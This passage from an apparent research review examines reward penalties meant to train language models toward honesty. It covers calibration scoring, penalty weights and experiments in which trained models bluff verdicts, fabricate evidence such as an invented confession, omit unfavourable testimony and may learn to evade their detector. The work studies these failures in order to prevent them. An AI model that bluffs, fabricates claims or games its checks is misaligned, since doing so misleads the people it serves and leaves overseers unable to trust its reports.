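where z is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The squared term is the Brier score, a measure from weather forecasting, and here it acts as a penalty on misstated confidence.

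Suppose the answer has a probability p of being right. The expected penalty is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which equals (q − p)² + p(1 − p). Subtracting this from p, the expected value of z, gives

expected reward = p² − (q − p)²

The second term is zero only when q = p, so stating the true probability is optimal. The expected reward is then p², which grows with p, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. The table shows the rewards for an answer with a 60% chance of being right.

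| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.51 | −0.09 | 0.27 |
| 0.6 | 0.84 | −0.36 | 0.36 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | −0.81 | 0.27 |
| 1 | 1 | −1 | 0.20 |

The correctness term is essential because, with the Brier penalty alone, a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0 would earn 0, while an honest attempt with p = 0.6 would average −0.24. Replacing the Brier score with a logarithmic one causes a similar problem even with the correctness term. An honest answer with p = 0.5 would average 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, less than the 0 for a deliberate error.

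Even with the Brier score, p² is almost flat near p = 0, so there is little incentive to improve on the hardest questions. Che and colleagues therefore recommend giving correctness a weight above 1. They prefer scored confidence to a penalty with an abstention option because the model must answer every question during training. The developer can decide afterwards which low-confidence answers to withhold.

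#### What confidence training improved

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA questions after removing some of the paragraphs needed to answer them. They measured *calibration error*, the average gap between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right. Training on correctness alone gave an error of 0.37, and adding the Brier term cut it to 0.03. Accuracy was about the same, at 63.0% without the term and 62.1% with it. On mathematics, calibration error fell from 0.26 to 0.10.

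A model can have a low calibration error without being able to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. If it is right 62% of the time, it could state 62% confidence in every answer and have no calibration error. Damani and colleagues therefore also measured how often a right answer received higher confidence than a wrong one. Chance is 0.5. On HotpotQA this measure rose from 0.50 to 0.69, so the model had learned something about which answers were likely to be wrong. On mathematics it reached 0.67, while a separate classifier trained to judge the answers reached 0.78.

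The benefit was smaller on unfamiliar questions. The calibration error averaged 0.21 across six other benchmarks, which was better than the untrained model's 0.40 but still large. The model also sometimes gave contradictory answers to the same question in different samples, with confidences that added up to more than 1.

*RL-ARC* (Lee and Lee, 2026) repeated the method on three models and found better calibration each time, but a larger loss of accuracy. On mathematics, accuracy was 0.6 to 2.0 points lower than with training on correctness alone for two Qwen models, and 7.4 points lower for a Llama model.

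Lee and Lee's own method also asks for the model's confidence in its reasoning. It penalises that confidence when the answer is wrong, and penalises the gap between the two confidences when the answer is right. Calibration improved further, and most of the lost accuracy on mathematics returned. But under their reward, a model no longer scores best by reporting its true probability of being right. If both extra penalties had a weight of 1, a model with an even chance of being right would do best by stating 40% confidence in its answer and 20% in its reasoning. The models started out overconfident, so some of the calibration gain may come from rewarding them for understating their confidence.

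### Whether the model becomes more honest

Better abstention and calibration make a model's statements more reliable, but none of these experiments measures what the model believes separately from what it says. Unlike MASK's pressure prompts, their questions also give the model no reason to lie. A fall in wrong answers could therefore come entirely from the model making fewer honest mistakes.

Abstention can also make a model less honest. Che and colleagues' collapsed models refused questions that they could still answer when forced. If a refusal means "I don't know the answer", these refusals were false claims of ignorance. A reward that gives 0 to every abstention gives them the same score as sincere refusals.

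Confidence scoring comes closer to rewarding honesty, because a model that knows its chance of being right does best by stating it. But the reward depends on how well the stated number matches the outcome, so an overconfident model that honestly states its belief gets less reward than it would by stating a lower number. Training could raise the reward equally by correcting the belief or by teaching the model to state a lower number than it believes.

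One way to tell these apart is to examine the model's internal states. Zhang and colleagues found that after accuracy training, a probe fitted to the trained model could still separate right answers from wrong ones about as well as before, even where the model's own confidence signals had weakened. If such a probe gave an answer a high probability of being right while the model stated 30% confidence, that would suggest the model had information its statement left out. It would not prove that the model lied, because information can be present in a model's internal states without affecting what it says.

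## Choosing the weight and changing it during training

Trainers can use the deterrence inequality to find the smallest penalty weight λ at which honesty yields more expected reward than lying, but only if they know the gain from lying and the detector's error rates. Otherwise, they can try several weights and compare the results, or calculate λ from the harm that errors cause. They can also have λ rise automatically while dishonesty exceeds a limit, or change it on a schedule.

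### Trying several weights

In a sweep, the trainer repeats the training run with different values of λ and plots task performance against the rate of dishonesty, with one point per run. The trainer discards any weight that another beats on both measures. The remaining points form a trade-off curve, and the trainer picks the point on it that best suits the product.

Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025) compared λ = 0, 10 and 50 in *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*. They penalised uncertainty in the reward model, so their results apply to honesty only by analogy. Their reward model gives each answer a bell curve of plausible scores instead of a single number. The penalty is the average overlap between that curve and those of other answers, and a large overlap means the reward model can't rank the answer with confidence. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model with PPO and had a judge compare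 its replies with GPT-4o's.

With no penalty, the model did about as well as one trained on an ordinary reward model, which reached a win rate of 49.1% after 640 steps and then got worse as it exploited scoring errors. At λ = 10, the win rate peaked at 54.7% after 960 steps. At λ = 50, the penalty outweighed the reward, and the model failed to explore or learn a stable strategy.

A weight of 10 is meaningful only relative to the rewards in this experiment. The overlap is at most 1, so the penalty could subtract up to 10 points, far more than the reward in a coding task that gives 1 point for passing. The experiment also tested only three weights, and an untested one such as 3 or 30 might have done better than 10.

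Honesty can change so abruptly with the weight that a sweep doesn't give a smooth curve. In one of Bottman and Oblomkov's tasks, increasing the reward for a verified honest answer from 0.62 to 0.83 raised the share of honest answers at the end of training from 0% to about 95%. At 0.72, two runs that differed only in their random seed ended at 76% and 35%. If a sweep uses one run per weight, its ranking of neighbouring weights could therefore be due to chance.

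The plotted dishonesty rate should also come from a second detector of the kind Cundy and Gleave recommend. Otherwise, the sweep may select the weight at which the model best evades the first detector.

### Deriving the weight from the stakes

A trainer can avoid the sweep by deciding how bad an error is. If a wrong answer does three times as much harm as a right answer does good, λ is 3, and by the abstention rule the model should answer only when it is at least 75% sure. But training at that weight may not produce a model that behaves this way.

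Bottman and Oblomkov tested this with their 1.5-billion-parameter school mathematics model. For this model, abstaining on every question earns more reward than answering every question once λ exceeds about 2.3. They trained the model for 100 steps at weights above and below that value.

| λ | Confidence at which answering pays | Problems answered after training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.59 | 0.37 | 97% and 99% (two runs) |
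| 1.88 | 0.65 | 97% |
| 2.93 | 0.75 | 94% |
| 9.4 | 0.90 | 1% or less (two runs) |

At λ = 2.93 the model should have lost reward by answering, but within 40 steps its accuracy on the problems it answered passed the 75% it needed. It also abstained fairly sensibly, on 11% of the problems it had solved in at most five of eight attempts before training and on 1% of the others. At λ = 9.4 its accuracy rose to only 77% and 80% in the two runs, well below the 90% it needed, and it stopped answering.

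A developer whose stakes justify λ = 9 should therefore start this model at a lower weight and use a schedule to raise it as the model becomes more accurate.

### A multiplier that follows the rate of dishonesty

A trainer who sets a limit d on the average penalty term, instead of pricing each lie, can let the training program adjust λ after each batch by the rule

λ ← max(0, λ + η × (measured rate − d))

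where η is a step size. If λ is 1, the limit is 2%, the detector flags 12% of answers and η is 5, the new weight is 1 + 5 × 0.10 = 1.5. If the next batch has a rate of 1%, λ falls slightly, to 1.45. A weight that enforces a limit in this way is a *Lagrange multiplier*, and *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) describes this kind of update as the standard one for constrained training on human preferences.

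Researchers began applying the approach to language models in 2023. Safe RLHF scores helpfulness with a reward model and safety with a separate cost model, and *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) builds on it. Also in 2023, Moskovitz and colleagues used multipliers to stop a model from over-optimising its reward. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) re-implements their method.

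#### Step size and ceiling

The step size η is hard to choose. The model takes time to respond to a higher penalty, so λ can keep rising after it is high enough, and then stay too high while the model overcorrects. *RedRFT* (2025), a benchmark for training models to attack other models, reports that a badly chosen step size made λ swing severely and destabilized training.

Some methods bound the multiplier. Moskovitz and colleagues used a smooth curve to keep theirs between −1 and 1. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* replaced the curve with a plain cut-off, because the curve made the multiplier change slowly and stay high for too long after the model had met the limit. *LACONIC* (2026), which limits the length of answers, caps λ. An honesty penalty needs a cap if the detector's false positive rate is above d, since λ would otherwise keep rising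 even if the model never lied. But the cap must be above the deterrence threshold, or lying will still increase the expected reward.

If the model learns to evade the detector, the measured rate of dishonesty falls and the rule reduces λ as if the model had become honest. A falling λ is therefore weak evidence of honesty unless a second detector also shows a drop in dishonesty.

#### Avoiding the step-by-step search

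*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) keeps λ fixed and applies the penalty only to the amount above the limit. A fixed weight can't oscillate, but the trainer has to choose it.

*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* finds the multiplier λ directly. For any fixed λ, the best policy under KL regularisation has a known formula, so the method only has to search for one number and needs no retraining. Suppose one in ten of the reference model's answers is a lie, each lie adds 1 to the reward before the penalty, the detector catches every lie, and the KL weight β is 0.5. The best policy then multiplies the odds of lying by e^((1 − λ)/0.5), and holding lies to 2% of answers requires a λ of about 1.85. The calculation relies on the reference model's answers, so it can't account for new kinds of lie that appear during training.

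#### Applications close to honesty

*HIPO* (2026) uses a multiplier in group-based reinforcement learning to make a model obey its system prompt, the developer's standing instructions. Like GDPO, it computes separate advantages, one for serving the user and one for obeying the instructions, and it multiplies the second by λ.

*Constrained Paraphrase Consistency for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) comes closer to the subject of honesty. It trains a detector of made-up claims and uses multipliers to keep the detector's verdicts consistent when the wording changes. But making the detector more consistent doesn't show whether a multiplier would make the model it checks more honest.

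### Raising the weight with the quality of the answer

*Baichuan-M3* (2026), the technical report on a medical language model, sets a different weight for each answer. A small model splits the answer into claims, and a search agent checks each claim against medical sources. The penalty term is the share of claims that the sources refute or leave uncertain, with more weight on claims close to the answer's main content. The penalty weight depends on the task reward R, a score between 0 and 1 for the quality of the medical answer:

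λ = σ(10 × (R − 0.85) / 0.2)

Here σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. The weight is close to 0 for poor answers and close to 1 for good ones. According to the report, a fixed penalty encourages short, cautious answers before the model has learned to reason about cases, and this formula delays the penalty until the model has learned to do so.

The table works out the total reward for answers with few and many unsupported claims.

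| Task reward | λ | Total with 5% unsupported | Total with 30% unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.007 | 0.750 | 0.748 |
| 0.85 | 0.5 | 0.825 | 0.700 |
| 0.95 | 0.993 | 0.900 | 0.652 |

In the last column, a better medical answer earns a lower total because the penalty grows faster than the task reward. Around the middle of the range, this happens whenever more than 8% of the claims lack support. Training could then favour a worse answer over a better one with the same share of unsupported claims. The average share in the reported runs was about 8% or less, so the problem may have affected few answers.

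In the finished model, 2.45% of claims were refuted, compared with 4.68% in a version trained without the penalty. Its score on HealthBench, a test of medical advice, was only slightly lower, at 65.1 compared with 66.2. In a separate comparison, a fixed penalty reduced false claims about as much as a varying one but lowered medical skill far more. The two penalties also weighted claims differently, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the benefit came from varying λ.

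*Baichuan-M3* also checks whether the remaining false claims match what the model's internal states indicate it knows. After training, 44.9% matched, a higher share than before. The report calls the remaining errors predominantly honest, although 44.9% is less than half. The increase suggests that the penalty removed a larger share of the claims that contradicted the model's knowledge than of its honest mistakes.

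### When a bluff always pays

Bottman and Oblomkov study training that rewards one answer without checking it, and derive when this will teach a model to give that answer dishonestly. In their code task, the model reads a Python function and calls it correct or buggy. If it says "buggy", it must give an input on which the function fails. For example, a function for the nth term of an arithmetic progression might use n − 2 where it should use n − 1. The model could then give a first term of 1, a step of 2 and n = 5, for which the function returns 7 instead of 9.

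Their main task is a logic puzzle with the same structure, in which the model must decide whether a goal follows from some facts and rules. The model receives a reward of b for claiming that the goal follows, even without a valid proof. It receives r for claiming that the goal doesn't follow, but only if it also correctly lists everything that does. When the goal doesn't follow, the model can falsely claim that it does and receive b, or answer honestly and try for r.

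#### The condition for honesty

Let p be the share of honest attempts that pass the check, r the reward for passing, and b the reward for a bluff. An honest attempt receives pr on average, so honesty is rewarded more than bluffing when pr > b. For one model, p started at 0.77 and b was 0.6, so r had to be above 0.6/0.77, or about 0.78.

This comparison leaves out the puzzles on which the goal does follow. There, "it follows" is the right answer, and training reinforces it. Because the model uses the same parameters for all the puzzles, this makes "it follows" more likely on the others too, where it is a bluff. Bottman and Oblomkov show that, to a first approximation, an update makes the model more honest only when

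p̃r/b > 1 + κ

Here p̃ is the success rate on puzzles where the model still gives both verdicts, because a group with only one verdict can't shift the balance between them. κ (kappa) is the pull from puzzles where the bluffer's verdict is right.

For the model with p = 0.77, p̃ was about 0.78 and κ started at about 2.7. Honesty would rise from the first update only if r exceeded 3.7 × 0.6/0.78, or about 2.85. But κ shrinks as the model settles on the right verdict for the puzzles whose goal follows. Once κ is near zero, r only has to exceed about 0.78 again.

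#### A penalty on honest failure

This reward contains no explicit penalty, but subtracting b from the reward for every outcome introduces one without changing any advantage. The table shows the result for r = 0.737.

| Answer when the goal doesn't follow | Reward | Reward minus 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Bluff | 0.6 | 0 |
| Honest, check passed | 0.737 | 0.137 |
| Honest, check failed | 0 | −0.6 |

In the last column, a failed honest attempt loses about 4.4 times as much as a successful one gains, so λ, as used in the abstention rule, is 4.4. With p = 0.77, an honest attempt averages about −0.03, which is worse than the 0 from bluffing. In general, λ = b/(r − b), and bluffing scores better on average than an honest attempt once λ exceeds p/(1 − p), which is about 3.3 for this p.

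If the penalty for rejected bug reports is too large for a code reviewer's skill, training teaches the reviewer to approve buggy code. A developer might choose such a penalty with good intentions, because reports of imaginary bugs waste everyone's time.

#### Seven tests of the threshold

Bottman and Oblomkov trained models with pr/b above and below 1 in seven conditions, using p measured before training. They counted a run as collapsed if at most 20% of its verdicts were honest at the end, and as surviving if at least 60% were. "Pre-trained" in the table means that the model was first trained with a reward given only for answers with valid proofs. In the mathematics row, collapse means abstaining on almost everything.

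| Condition | p | Nearest ratio where every run collapsed | Nearest ratio where every run survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-step puzzles | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Two-step, pre-trained | 0.86 | 0.60 | 1.10 |
| Three-step puzzles | 0.66 | 0.80 | 1.07 |
| Three-step, pre-trained | 0.77 | none | 1.07 |
| Code, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 0.735 | 0.95 | 2.00 |
| Code, Phi-3.5-mini | 0.708 | 0.95 | 2.00 |
| School mathematics | 0.701 | 0.78 | 0.94 |

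No run above 1 collapsed. Four of the six rows with both figures are consistent with a threshold of 1, but in the first and last rows models survived below 1. This is good support for a formula with no fitted constants, though the ranges for code are wide and many of the figures come from only one run each.

#### The race below the threshold

Honesty can recover even when pr/b starts below 1, because p changes during training. At pr/b = 0.95 on the two-step puzzles, bluffing earns slightly more reward at first, so honest attempts become rarer. But the checker rewards only valid attempts, so the remaining honest attempts improve, raising p. If the ratio passes 1 before honest attempts disappear, honesty recovers. In all four runs that started at 0.95, honesty fell and then rose again to between 68% and 85% as p reached about 0.87.

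To test this explanation, Bottman and Oblomkov replaced the checker with a lottery that rewarded honest verdicts at random. The average reward was the same at the start, but getting better earned nothing extra. All nine lottery runs below the threshold collapsed. Of the nine matching runs with a checker, five survived, two collapsed and two ended in between.

Before running the three-step puzzles at 0.92, they also forecast that each run with a checker had a 4–13% chance of surviving and that every lottery run would collapse. None of the three runs with a checker survived. Those runs ended 20–47% honest, while the lottery runs ended at 0.2% or less.

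A multiplier λ that starts at zero may also rise too late, because raising it has no effect once every sampled answer is a lie. If half of all answers are lies, the limit is 2% and η is 0.1, λ rises by about 0.05 per step and takes 25 steps to reach 1.2. One of the three-step runs went from 94% honest to 2% in 20 steps.

#### The dip above the threshold

When the ratio is just above 1, honesty falls early in training because κ is still large. On the two-step puzzles, runs with ratios of 1.07 and 1.25 fell from 99% honest to between 84% and 94%, then recovered to between 94% and 98%. The drop was larger on code. At a ratio of 1.25, the share of buggy programs that the Qwen model called buggy fell from 66% to 0% and had recovered to only 39% by the end of training.

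Training only on buggy programs removes κ, and the dip disappeared in the one run that did this. After ten steps, the Qwen model called 92% of the buggy programs buggy, compared with 26% when the training set also included correct programs. By step 30, however, it also called every correct program buggy.

#### Too much reward for honesty

The spillover also works in the other direction. If a verified bug report earns a much larger reward than a verdict of "correct", the model becomes more likely to say "buggy" about everything. Bottman and Oblomkov predicted from measurements made before training that this would begin on code at a reward ratio of about 2.2.

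| Ratio | Qwen: buggy called buggy | Qwen: correct called correct | Phi: buggy called buggy | Phi: correct called correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 66% | 80% | 65% | 74% |
| 0.95 | 0% | 100% | 3% | 100% |
| 1.25 | 39% | 97% | 49% | 94% |
| 2 | 74% | 79% | 66% | 78% |
| 3 | 93% | 45% | 87% | 52% |

In the runs at a ratio of 3, mentioned earlier, both models called about half of the correct programs buggy. With equal numbers of buggy and correct programs, a ratio of 2 gives the best overall accuracy, but this is only 76.5% for Qwen and 72% for Phi, about 3 points higher than before training. Changing the ratio mostly shifted errors between buggy and correct programs.

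Bottman and Oblomkov cite a similar result on flattery. Cheng and colleagues (2026) trained a model to stop agreeing with false mathematical statements, and the share of true statements it called false rose from 38.5% to 51.5%.

#### Generous first, then strict

If training raises p, a reward that would make the starting model collapse may be safe later. Bottman and Oblomkov therefore suggest starting with a high r/b and cutting r once the model's current success rate, pₜ, is high enough that pₜr/b exceeds 1 at the target ratio. In terms of λ = b/(r − b), the trainer starts with a light penalty on honest failures and raises it.

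They tried this once on the two-step puzzles, with 100 steps at λ = 0.35 followed by 100 at λ = 4.4. The first phase raised p from 0.77 to 0.87 and the highest safe λ from about 3.3 to about 6.5. After λ increased, the model stayed between 89% and 99% honest. Models trained at λ = 4.4 from the start fell to between 6% and 48% honest before recovering.

On the three-step puzzles, the generous phase rewarded only valid proofs and raised p from 0.66 to 0.77. At the same target reward, pr/b was then 1.07 instead of 0.92. Three runs with this phase stayed at least 67% honest throughout and ended at 78–82%. Three runs without it fell to between 4% and 15% and ended at 20–47%.

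The three successful runs all started from the same pre-trained model, so they provide little evidence about how reliably the first phase works. That model also had 200 more training steps than the one it was compared with. The lottery offers some evidence that the quality of the first phase matters. When the generous phase on the two-step puzzles gave rewards at random, p did not rise, and after the cut the model fell to 29% honest before recovering to 83%.

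#### Whether the collapsed models are lying

Bottman and Oblomkov measure honesty by whether the verdict is true, so a collapsed model might simply have lost the ability to tell whether a goal follows. They checked this with a probe fitted to the two-step model before training. In the ten models that collapsed, the probe still scored a random puzzle whose goal followed higher than one whose goal didn't in 92–99% of comparisons, so the models had kept the distinction even though their answers didn't reflect it.

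But the probe's scores had shifted, so with its original cut-off it classed 55–98% of the puzzles whose goal didn't follow as puzzles whose goal did, in line with the models' answers. This makes bluffing a more likely explanation than ignorance, but it doesn't show what the models believed.

The experiments used models of 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters, trained for at most 200 steps at a time, on artificial puzzles, school mathematics and programs with one planted bug. The puzzle reward deliberately gave credit for unproved claims, although the checker could have verified both verdicts. All the code runs used a single seed. The formula assumes GRPO without division by the standard deviation. Bottman and Oblomkov calculate that the division would move the threshold on the two-step puzzles to about r = b, but they did not train a model that way.

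### What to measure before and during a run

The trainer first needs to measure p, the rate at which the model succeeds when it tries to answer honestly, because p limits how heavily the trainer can penalise honest failure. The estimate needs a large sample. If p is 0.77, 100 independent attempts give a standard error of about 4 percentage points, which is enough to move a ratio of 1.05 below 1. With 2,000 attempts, the standard error is about 1 point. For the deterrence inequality, the trainer also needs the gain from lying and the detector's two error rates.

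During the run, the trainer should measure the success rate again on fresh prompts, along with the share of sampled answers that are still honest attempts, to help distinguish a temporary drop in honesty from a collapse. If honesty is falling but pₜr/b is above 1 and honest attempts still appear, the run may recover. If the ratio is below 1 and honest attempts are running out, the trainer should go back to an earlier copy of the model and use a lighter penalty on honest failures. The sampled answers matter more than the model's most likely answer. In the Qwen code run at 1.25, the most likely answer was a bluff on every buggy test program by step 30, yet the model later recovered part of its honesty.

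The trainer should also track errors on prompts where the suspect answer is right, such as correct programs that the model calls buggy. The ratio of 3 would have looked best if honesty had been measured only on the buggy programs.

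## Penalties for deception and inconsistency in persuasion and dialogue

When developers train a model to persuade, the task reward depends on the listener's reaction, so a false claim that convinces the listener earns as much as a true one. No test suite or answer key lowers the reward for false claims, so unless the listener catches the falsehood, only the penalty can push the model towards honesty.

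### Training to win without a penalty

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two models of about 8 billion parameters, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win over simulated audiences. The models wrote sales pitches for Amazon products, campaign statements for political candidates and social media posts about news articles. Each model wrote two versions of every text, and 20 simulated people with different life stories, all played by GPT-4o-mini, chose between them. El and Zou then fine-tuned the model on the version the majority preferred, a method called rejection fine-tuning. In a variant called text feedback, the model also learned to predict what the audience thought of each version. Both methods are simpler than GRPO because they discard the losing version instead of making it less likely. El and Zou instructed the models to stay truthful, but the training did not penalise falsehoods.

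GPT-4o then compared each sales pitch with the product description and flagged misrepresentations. One pitch, for example, described a watch case as silicone, although the description didn't mention the material.

| Model and method | Win rate against the untrained model | Misrepresentation before | Misrepresentation after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 50.1% | 0.91% | 1.43% |
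| Qwen, text feedback | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Llama, rejection fine-tuning | 56.3% | 2.28% | 2.41% |
| Llama, text feedback | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |

All four rates rose, but the largest rise, on 1,024 test products, was only from about 9 pitches to 15, which could easily be due to chance, and it came with almost no gain in sales. The abstract reports a 6.3% increase in sales alongside a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the sales figure is for Llama with rejection fine-tuning and the deception figure is for Llama with text feedback.

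The changes in the other two tasks were larger and less consistent. With text feedback, the share of Qwen's social media posts that contained disinformation rose from 1.66% to 4.79%, while Llama's fell from 7.78% to 5.53%. Disinformation in campaign statements rose in all four runs. When El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience defined only by traits such as age, sex and income, disinformation did not change on average. Training for approval can therefore increase falsehood, but it did not do so reliably in these experiments.

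### A prosecutor rewarded for convictions

Wei and colleagues found a much larger effect with GRPO in the persuasion study that supplied the distinction between fabrication and misrepresentation. They trained models to play a prosecutor in 1,121 criminal trials from London's Old Bailey between 1674 and 1913, and tested them on another 100. The prosecutor receives a numbered list of evidence and argues for conviction over three rounds. After each round, a larger model playing a juror estimates the probability that the defendant is guilty. The reward is the juror's final probability minus the initial one, plus a small bonus for correct formatting. It doesn't depend on whether the defendant is guilty.

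The stubborn juror starts at a probability of 0.1. Before training, Qwen3-4B shifted this juror's belief by an average of 0.49 and Qwen3-8B by 0.37. After 100 training steps, both averaged 0.86 out of a possible 0.9. Over the same steps, fabricated claims rose from about one per game to more than six. In a case about a sailor's stolen clothes, the trained prosecutor cited a handwritten confession and surveillance footage from a pub, neither of which was in the evidence.

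The instructions told the prosecutor to be honest about what it presented. They also told the juror that any evidence the prosecutor revealed was true, and there was no defence lawyer to object. This setup rewarded fabrication unusually well, and the size of the increase may not carry over to listeners who can check claims. The prosecutor also fabricated more when the juror was harder to convince. By the end of training, about 73% of games with a neutral juror contained false information, compared with nearly all games with a stubborn one.

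The models also fabricated more in two settings they had not been trained on, selling a house and giving nutrition advice. Each scenario supplied a fixed list of facts, as the court scenario did.

Wei and colleagues labelled 8,800 games for 42 persuasion strategies to find out which ones the reward favoured. They measured how strongly each strategy was associated with the juror's final belief, adjusting for the case, model and prompt. Misrepresentation, false information and dictating the juror's conclusion had some of the strongest associations, but so did logical argument. Honest persuasion could therefore also earn a high reward, but nothing in the training favoured it over deception.

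### A penalty for each forbidden strategy

Wei and colleagues classed 11 of the 42 strategies as misaligned. Four are *distortive*: false information, misrepresentation, false promises and rumours. The other seven are *coercive*, and include threats, misstating the burden of proof, and "belief coercion", which means telling the juror what to conclude or what probability to assign. The detector, which is the same model that plays the juror, reads the prosecutor's arguments and decides whether each strategy appears. The penalised reward is

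reward = final belief − initial belief + 0.1 × format score − 0.3 × number of misaligned strategies used

A prosecutor who moves the juror from 0.1 to 0.9 earns 0.8 before the format bonus. If the detector finds false information and belief coercion, the total falls to 0.2, which is less than the 0.4 the prosecutor would earn for an honest argument that moves the juror to 0.5.

All the penalised runs used a prompt that defined the permitted and forbidden strategies. Before some runs, Wei and colleagues also fine-tuned the prosecutor on clean demonstrations, which were 614 games in which the detector had found no misaligned strategy. The best demonstrations came from a stronger model, GPT-5.4-mini. The table shows the changes after 200 steps with the penalty.

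| Starting point | Qwen3-4B: misaligned strategies | Qwen3-4B: belief shift | Qwen3-8B: misaligned strategies | Qwen3-8B: belief shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | −56.7% | +27.3% | −55.3% | +26.0% |
| Prompt and GPT-5.4-mini demonstrations | −72.1% | +31.0% | −60.5% | +48.5% |

Wei and colleagues don't state the baseline for these percentages, but the wording suggests it is each run's own starting point. If so, the penalised models still became more persuasive, but much less so than models trained with the outcome reward alone. That reward increased the belief shift by about 76% for the smaller model and 132% for the larger one. The comparison is rough because the outcome-only runs used a simpler prompt and half as many steps.

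Demonstrations from the stronger model improved both measures, probably because they gave the prosecutor effective honest arguments to build on. Training the prosecutor on its own clean games instead made little difference.

Neither the prompt nor the demonstrations worked well without the penalty. The prompt alone reduced misaligned strategies by 6.2% and 13.8% before reinforcement learning, and demonstrations reduced them further, but the models quickly returned to these strategies once training rewarded only the juror's belief. In one game, the prosecutor listed "no false claims" in its reasoning as a rule it would follow, then invented a dated threatening letter.

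### Why fabrication outlasted coercion

Most of the reduction came from coercive strategies, and distortion was harder to remove. One likely reason is that coercion is often a matter of phrasing. A prosecutor can drop "I urge you to update your belief" and keep the rest of the argument, but can't drop an invented confession when the argument depends on it.

The form of the penalty may also have contributed. The detector's mark for false information is 1 whether the prosecutor fabricates one claim or six, so fabrications after the first add no penalty. Suppose an honest argument would bring the juror to 0.5 and six fabrications would bring the juror to 0.95. The gain is 0.45 and the penalty is 0.3, so fabricating increases the net reward even if the detector never misses it. By the deterrence inequality, even with a perfect detector, the weight would have to exceed 0.9 to rule out every such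 case, since a fabrication could account for the whole shift. Wei and colleagues report results for only one non-zero weight. Their detector already lists each fabricated claim, so a trainer could also penalize each one.

Wei and colleagues tested another explanation, that the model fabricates because it can't tell that its claims are unsupported. They had found that checkpoints from later in training accepted more fabricated claims as true. They therefore trained the prosecutor to classify statements as true or false while it was learning to persuade, using four kinds of example:

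- fabricated claims from earlier games
- genuine items of evidence
- genuine items with one detail changed
- paraphrases of genuine items

Recognition of fabrications became almost perfect, but the number of misaligned strategies per game stayed about the same as in unpenalised training. The penalty, by contrast, reduced misaligned strategies but did not significantly improve recognition.

A model trained this way may even be less honest than before, because what was once an error becomes a lie if the model recognises the fabrication as false and still presents it to the juror.

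#### What the penalty doesn't cover

None of the 11 strategies covers withholding evidence. In the stolen-clothes case, one defendant's wife testified that she had carried the bag into the front room herself and didn't know how it had reached the back room, where a constable found the clothes. After training with the penalty, the prosecutor no longer invented a confession or a video. In the two rounds that Wei and colleagues print, it also never mentioned her testimony, and the juror's score rose from 0.1 to 0.82. The juror's instructions included a warning that a prosecutor may reveal only part of the evidence, but a customer talking to a sales assistant might not get one.

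#### One model in three roles

The model that plays the juror also calculates the penalty and measures the result, so the reported reductions could partly reflect evasion of the detector. Wei and colleagues asked doctoral students to review the detector's verdicts on 30 games. The students agreed with 95% of the verdicts, and Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.81. This is good agreement, but the students saw the detector's verdicts before giving their own, and the games came from untrained models and from penalised models after 100 training steps. The main results are for 200 steps, which gave the prosecutor twice as long to find wording that the detector misses.

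The trends were similar with a 14-billion-parameter prosecutor, with a different juror (DeepSeek-V4-Flash), and in the house and nutrition settings, so the results don't depend on one listener or one courtroom game. Ruling out evasion of the detector would require testing with a second one.

### Penalising what the listener comes to believe

A penalty can instead depend on the effect of the conversation. In *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, the penalty is how much further the house buyer's beliefs are from the facts after the conversation than before it, a measure called belief misalignment. Across 60 dialogues, this measure correlated at 0.79 with human ratings of deception, compared with 0.67 for counting the statements that a judge model called deceptive.

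Such a penalty rewards disclosure. If the buyer assumes that the neighbourhood is quiet, a seller that discloses the noise makes the buyer's belief more accurate and improves its own score. Under Wei and colleagues' penalty, a seller that kept quiet about the noise would not be penalised.

Abdulhai and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B as the seller on about 9,700 dialogue pairs. They used PPO and KTO, a method that learns from examples labelled good or bad. Both measures in the table run from 0 to 1.

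| Training | Task reward | Belief misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| Standard instruction-tuned model | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on filtered dialogues | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| KTO, task reward only | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| KTO, misalignment only | 0.39 | 0.28 |
| KTO, both | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| PPO, misalignment only | 0.40 | 0.11 |

Training with PPO reduced deception by 77.6%, from 0.49 for the instruction-tuned model to 0.11. The task reward fell by about a quarter, from 0.53 to 0.40, which the paper describes as no significant sacrifice. Some loss is reasonable because the house never fully matches what the buyer wants, so an honest seller should lose some viewings.

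However, it isn't clear that the penalty caused the drop in task reward. KTO on the task reward alone also ended at 0.40, so the reward fell even when it was the only training target. Something else in the training may have lowered it in all of these runs. Supervised fine-tuning on filtered dialogues, which involves no reinforcement learning, cut misalignment to 0.25 without lowering the task reward.

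The PPO result also gives little evidence about how to balance a penalty against a task reward. The paper describes a reward that combines the two, but the label of the best run and the caption of the results table indicate that this run used misalignment alone. The KTO run that used both scored almost the same as the one that used only misalignment.

### Holding a speaker to what it has said

Penalties for contradicting a stated position are older than GRPO. Shi, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Refine and Imitate*, trained a chatbot based on GPT-2 to ask people for donations to the charity Save the Children. At each turn the model wrote ten possible replies, and each received a reward:

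- 10 for the reply that a human had given in the original conversation
- 3 for an acceptable reply that used a persuasion strategy
- 2 for any other acceptable reply
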